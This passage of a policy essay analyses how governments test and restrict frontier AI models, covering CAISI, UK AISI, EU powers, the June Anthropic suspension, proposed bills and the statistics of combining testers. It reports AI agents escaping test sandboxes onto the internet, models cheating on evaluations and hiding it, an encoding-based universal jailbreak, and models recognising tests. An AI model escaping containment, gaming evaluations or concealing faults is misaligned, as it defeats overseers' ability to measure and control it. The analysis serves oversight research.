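The order therefore leaves large gaps. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the review could miss dangerous models: developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a tempting target for hackers. Sanders adds that the order applies only to models a company plans to release, so a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes without telling anyone. The order might even encourage companies to keep more models in-house.

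Companies may still feel pressure to take part. When the order came out, the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and later that month the government used export controls to suspend access to two of those models. A competitor that saw this might hesitate to refuse a voluntary test. But it may then cooperate out of fear of officials' discretion, which is harder to predict or challenge than a law.

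### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its findings within the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

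The reason, according to the *Journal*'s sources, was growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can break into does help attackers decide which model to steal or jailbreak, and what to ask it. But this is mainly a reason to leave out details. Officials could publish a model's overall rating, or how it compares with earlier models, without giving attackers much more than they could learn from the developer's own announcement.

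Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. Budd argued that published evaluations help other researchers and companies build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI had warned the public about security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models so that American businesses could avoid them. He did not oppose a role for the NSA, and asked the two agencies to work together and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

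The second argument is stronger, because secrecy does little good when the model is open. Attackers can download DeepSeek's models and test them themselves, so they learn little from a CAISI report, while a hospital or small business without its own testers can learn a great deal. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, are public and concern its abilities in June, so the pause probably did not cover every report.

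### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. An official said it had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By the next day, the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

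Little has become public since. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, the government sent it 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages revealed little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

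The nonprofit's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret terms and criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and warned that they also lead to avoidable mistakes. A government has good reasons to hide its test questions, but it is much harder to see how attackers would benefit from knowing which companies take part, how many models the government has tested and how long the tests lasted. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the frontier the framework covers.

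On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The next day a White House task force declared that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

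Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed that by the end of the year each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies will hire the auditors, this part of the government's policy brings back the client relationship that a public tester avoids.

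### AISI in the United Kingdom

The British government set up AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for early access, but it has more than three times as many staff and publishes far more of its findings. It can also test open-weight models, or closed models already on sale, without permission.

AISI runs two main kinds of test. It measures what a model can do, for instance by having it attack a practice network with the cyber filters off. It also attacks the model's safeguards to find out how much work it would take a criminal to get past them. For the safeguard tests, OpenAI has given AISI helpful-only models and let it read the reasoning of the system that screens users' requests. This lets testers see why an attack failed and adjust it, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal.

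The second kind of test has led to the clearest changes. In 2025 AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI used them to improve its filters. The same year AISI found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's models that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had restructured its safeguards in response, instead of only blocking that one attack. The companies have an interest in appearing responsive, but both of their accounts describe specific faults and repairs.

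AISI has also measured whether safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, but they still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The comparison is valuable because the same team attacked both models, which rarely happens when each developer chooses its own testers.

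AISI has no regulatory power. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix anything, so OpenAI was free to release GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI. Its influence comes from its skill, which makes its tests useful to developers, and from the embarrassment its published findings could cause. Both are most effective for faults that developers already want to fix.

### The European Union's legal powers

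The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the American and British testers lack. These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to use them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

The Commission normally starts by asking a provider for documents. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not show whether the provider is obeying the law, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can trigger such an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

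If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

A public authority's power to withdraw a model works much better when the weights are closed, because no provider can recall published copies. This is a strong argument for closed weights, provided that the authority uses the power.

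In the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from cybersecurity tests onto the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the European Commission's AI Office was looking into both companies and had asked how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

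Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. However, the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions.

Both sides can find support in this wording. The companies could argue that they were testing unreleased models in what they meant to be a simulation, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission could reply that an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. It could also argue that the exclusion no longer applies once the provider has released the model in Europe, so the exclusion may cover some incidents and not others.

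If the companies are right, the EU's powers would begin only at release, but much of the danger from highly capable agents comes earlier. The American order has a similar gap because it does not cover models that companies use only internally. A regulator could then fine a company for how it sells a model but not for what the model did to others during testing, although ordinary laws against hacking might still apply.

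### Joint testing between governments

Governments have also tried testing models together. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, answering faithfully from a given text, and abilities in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes ran the same test changed the scores, which matters for any system in which one country relies on another's results.

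In 2025 the network tested two more open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The institutes also compared the AI model that graded the answers with human reviewers, and found that its reliability varied in the same ways. A later exercise on AI agents covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking models.

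The network's first two exercises used open-weight models, which made cooperation simple because every institute could run its own copy without asking the developer. With a closed model, each institute needs separate permission. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' consent. No other governments took part. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

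### The request to test in America first

AISI also depended on the consent of another government. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026) quotes a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

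The security argument is plausible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American government networks could be dangerous if anyone else had it. But AISI had tested such models for years, and a close ally that finds a flaw is likely to report it. Developers also often leave only days for outside tests, so if the two governments test one after the other, AISI may get the model too late to change anything.

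The White House's request does not fully explain why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) links the two but dates the request to late September, weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September. Either the White House made its request weeks before anyone reported it, or Anthropic had its own reasons for not submitting the model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the case reported in September was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

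On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, and published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

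## Dividing authority among several institutions

Overseeing a model involves five jobs: setting the standard it has to meet, testing it, checking the testers, deciding whether people may use it, and hearing appeals against that decision. An institution that does several of these jobs can easily miss its own mistakes. If the people who wrote a test also decide which models passed, nobody else is in a position to notice that the test was bad. But each additional institution slows decisions, and some dangers need a quick response.

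In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did most of these jobs itself, in private, when it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department that used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that the order was so broad that it had to switch off both models for everyone. Its weaker models stayed available.

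The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic that the government had learned of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards and gave access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic believed that the method worked in only one instance, and that it would get similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the order. According to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, the order's most likely legal basis is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent letters of this kind to stop sales of chips and chip-making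 equipment to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

Technical testers had no visible role. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and neither Kahn nor Just Security mentions a test, by CAISI or anyone else, of how broadly the jailbreak worked. The jailbreak's breadth was the main factual dispute, and a competent tester could probably have settled much of it within days by trying the method on a range of hacking tasks and then on GPT-5.5.

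The administration said it feared that hostile actors would get around the safeguards. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos Preview and jailbreaks of Fable 5 had given it some grounds for this fear. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, commented that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. The order may have been the government's second choice, since Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

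Critics suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and that the administration had until then loudly opposed restrictions on exporting American AI models.

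Based on the public facts, the letter could have come from an official with good evidence or from one with a grudge. Outsiders could not tell which because of the secrecy.

In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release to check for weaknesses, and would set up research teams to address the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. With such a scale, the government and Anthropic could at least have used the same measure of severity in their June dispute.

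Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Bove's account of the terms includes no test that the model failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Commerce had applied an unwritten standard, ordered the suspension and decided when to end it, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the same department to get the suspension lifted.

Anthropic objected to the lack of a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts", but it did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. By October several designs for such a process had been proposed, including one by Anthropic.

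### Who would hold each job

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It relies on government-licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. On 23 July the sponsors turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a single national standard. Critics compared it with Anthropic's own draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October.

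LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

Illinois has gone further by passing SB 315, a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposed changes to the cyber testing that Executive Order 14409 assigns to the NSA.

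| | Sets the standard | Tests | Checks the testers | Decides on release | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress, with detailed rules from Commerce | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | CAISI | The developer | Courts, if an attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, with detailed rules from a new Commerce official | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The same Commerce official | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The Secretary, then a federal court |
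| Illinois SB 315 | The state legislature | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Nobody licenses them federally; the law describes their qualifications | The developer | Courts, if the state attorney general sues |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress alone | An evaluator that registers with Commerce | Evaluators certify themselves | The developer, unless a federal court blocks the model | Higher federal courts |
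| Federation of American Scientists | The NSA for dangerous models; NIST for trusted partners | Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department, which picks the centres | The developer; agencies decide only which models need government testing | The executive order names nobody |

In every row, the developer ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The designs differ in what an outsider can do when that decision looks wrong.

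### Taking one job from the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a "covered" model and also decides which models cross it, which leaves no outside expert to catch an error. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

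These centres already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would keep final authority. The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a hospital or power company that wants early access currently cannot find out how to qualify.

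This proposal would remove the developer's influence over the tester but not the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays them under other contracts, so a centre that kept contradicting the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. The Federation of American Scientists also accepts that adding another assessor would take more time, and the order allows the government at most 30 days. The proposal would probably be good at catching honest technical mistakes, but it would be weaker against a decision that senior officials had already made.

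### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan would have private organizations do the testing instead. Under the June draft, any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, since a developer could fully comply with a weak one.

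The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. It also says the draft lets state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports and sue alongside the federal government so that Washington "isn't a single point of failure". If a federal administration chose not to act on a bad report, California or Illinois still could. But the draft gave no agency the power to veto a release, as Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC*.

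The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps licensed verifiers but moves the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan naming the tests and measurements it will use. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. A developer then hires a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.

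The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted version, but officials can demand the full text and challenge redactions that seem too broad. This would improve on METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, in which nobody outside the two organisations could judge whether Anthropic had redacted too much.

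A developer that fails to respond faces fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the corrections, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when they become mandatory. Much of the verifiers' influence would therefore depend on rules that do not exist yet.

The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had found the fault, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the verifier, because the bill protects it from everything except wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence,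 and the government may discover the carelessness only after a disaster.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, values competition among verifiers because they can develop different methods while all answering to one public standard. But competition can also make testers lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that under Anthropic's draft, unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A licence sets a minimum standard, but the developer still chooses among the verifiers that meet it and may prefer the least demanding one.

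The FRONTIER Act covers fewer companies than the June draft did. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. A developer that had spent $9 billion would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. The same clause mentions advances in training efficiency, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model could then need less computing power.

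### The first mandatory audits

SB 315 made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate frontier developers' safety practices and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three states' similar rules to work as a national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere.

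Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These fines are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a published finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more. Lawmakers amended the bill to clarify who can be an auditor and what the audit must include, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

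Congress may override the Illinois law before anyone carries out an audit under it. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on auditing frontier developers. The June draft would have let states regulate again after three years, to force Congress to revisit the subject. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date, so Illinois could not bring back stronger verifiers if the federal ones turned out to be weak.

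### Whether the court comes first or last

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set the same threshold for stopping a model, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who has to persuade whom.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not need a technical assessment at this stage and can skip the warning if there is no time for one. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. The developer can then challenge the order in a federal court in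 Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Under the bill, a provisional order as short as the June suspension could end before any court was able to review it. In that case, the only hearing would be before the Secretary, who would also have issued the order, or before an officer the Secretary had picked.

The bill would still have improved on what happened in June. The Secretary would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, describe what made the model dangerous and state the conditions for lifting the order, so Anthropic would have known what to fix. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign buyers, might still be able to use export controls.

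One definition in the bill excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless they can find it only in other AI models. This exception bears on Anthropic's defence that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and it keeps the baseline for marginal risk from rising with each new model.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to petition a federal court and prove its case there to have a model suspended. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the model would presumably stay available until the court ruled.

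Hashim (2026) sets out the objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, so a court with no technical staff could overrule both. Under the draft, the court must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft omits the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

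Hashim also finds improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). After the criticism, the company admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

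The draft is easier to understand as a response to the events of June. A company that had lost its best product to an unexplained letter would naturally want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. A judge protects well against a vindictive official, but a week of hearings could be too long if someone is already using a model to help make a weapon. The FRONTIER Act handles that case better, and its weakness is easier to repair. Requiring testers outside Commerce to examine the model during the first days of a provisional order would give both the Secretary and the developer evidence without delaying the order.

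Either power, like the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, works much better with closed weights. A FRONTIER Act order covers modified versions of a model as well as the original, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

### When several testers help

Dividing the jobs among institutions does not determine how many testers should examine each model. A second tester helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first.

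Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each tester has a hypothetical 40% chance of missing it. If three testers work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

Now suppose that half of each tester's misses have a shared cause. They might all use the same public benchmark, for example, or all receive a version of the model that refuses to show the ability. The shared cause operates 20% of the time, and then all three miss. In the other 80% of cases, each tester misses independently a quarter of the time, which brings each one's total back to 40%. The chance that all three miss is now:

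0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21

Three testers with a shared blind spot therefore all miss the danger about 21% of the time, more than three times as often as three independent testers. Hiring more testers with the same blind spot hardly helps. Ten of them would still all miss the danger 20% of the time, compared with about once in 10,000 cases for ten independent testers.

Separate institutions can all miss the same risk if they have the same limited access to a model. In the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning brought back knowledge that prompting had not revealed. Three organisations that could only send prompts would probably have agreed that the model was safe. Their agreement would have looked reassuring, but they would have agreed because none of them could fine-tune the model.

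A regulator should therefore prioritize variety in methods and access over adding more testers. One tester could prompt the model, another could fine-tune it, and a third could examine its internals or the company's records. They should not share results until all have finished, because a tester who knows that two others found nothing may stop looking too soon.

The FRONTIER Act only partly divides authority among institutions. Different verifiers may use different methods, but a developer needs to hire only one of them. Competition among verifiers would therefore produce a variety of methods across the industry without giving any single model a second check. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and could do so routinely for the most capable models, preferably using a second verifier with different methods.

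### Combining the testers' findings

More testers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of reporting a danger in a safe model. If any one of three testers can block a release, the chance that a safe model is blocked is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring more testers to agree before a release is blocked reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models through. The table assumes that the testers' errors are independent.

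| Rule for blocking a model | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only tester objects | 40% | 5% |
| Any of three objects | 6.4% | 14% |
| Two of three object | 35% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 78% | 0.01% |

Majority voting catches only slightly more dangers than one tester working alone. When testers often miss dangers, two of them seldom find the same one, so a majority rule discards most of what the best-placed tester finds. Requiring unanimity is far worse, because a developer would almost never have to stop if every tester first had to agree on a problem.

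A temporary hold is a better compromise. Any tester could stop a release for a few days, and a separate body would then investigate the specific danger reported. Suppose this investigation dismisses nine out of ten false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real danger in ten. The share of safe models permanently blocked falls from 14% to 1.4%, and the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 6.4% to about 16%. That is still less than half the share that gets through under majority voting. Investigating a reported danger is also easier than searching a whole model for unknown ones, because the investigators know where to look.

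The right rule also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Blocking a safe model for a week costs money and delays useful work, but the developer can release it afterwards. Releasing a dangerous model through an API is worse, though the developer can still withdraw it. The developer cannot withdraw published weights, which is a reason to let a single well-supported objection delay publication even if the same objection would not delay an API release.

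None of the bills gives testers the power to impose a hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to act. This keeps a private company from shutting down another company's product, which is a reasonable precaution because the verifier may be wrong. But if the Secretary does nothing, the model stays in use.

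## What tests can miss

A test that brings out a dangerous capability proves that the model has it, as long as the result is genuine. If testers don't find the capability, the model may still have it, even when the testers are skilled, well funded and have deep access.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has some dangerous ability at 20%. As in the earlier example, testers miss a real danger 40% of the time and raise a false alarm on 5% of safe models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability is then:

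after an alarm: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

after a clean result: (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

The alarm nearly quadruples the estimate, while the clean result halves it. If the testers missed 80% of real dangers, a clean result would lower the estimate only from 20% to 17%.

Testers can miss fewer capabilities by trying harder. Alignment tests, which examine what a model tends to do, are more difficult because testers must also guess which situations will bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build alignment tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use.

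Alarming results can mislead too, because a model may pass a capability test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them afterwards. AISI therefore reads test transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is a sensible precaution, but reviewers could still miss the cheating that matters most.

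### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating spoiled METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, even though OpenAI had given METR a version of the model without safeguards, access to its raw chain of thought, and a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex coding software.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

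The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How testers count cheating can make a large difference to a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is probably under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 80%. If testers exclude the five tasks it cheated on, it succeeds on three of the remaining five, or 60%. In both of those cases, its time horizon is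 probably over 20 hours.

None of the three methods answers the original question, because a model that cheats might have been unable to do the task honestly, or might have been able to but found a quicker way. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it needed most, so the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The figure of more than 270 hours was far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

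METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied on the developer's own figures because the independent measurement had failed.

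METR tested OpenAI's model mainly for capability, but it also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these faults, which suggested that it would also catch more serious ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide them. An ordinary test before release cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its faults better, so METR thinks testers need deep access to the company's internal systems.

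The reassurance is limited, however, because a company that notices open misbehaviour hasn't shown that its monitoring would also catch misbehaviour that a more careful model hides, which is harder to detect.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. To predict a model's behaviour in use, testers must assume that it behaves in much the same way during the test. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the testers will miss most real dangers, and a clean result will barely change the 20% estimate in the earlier calculation.

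AI models once rarely raised the possibility that they were being tested. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarked on being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, and gives a later figure of 20.6%. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

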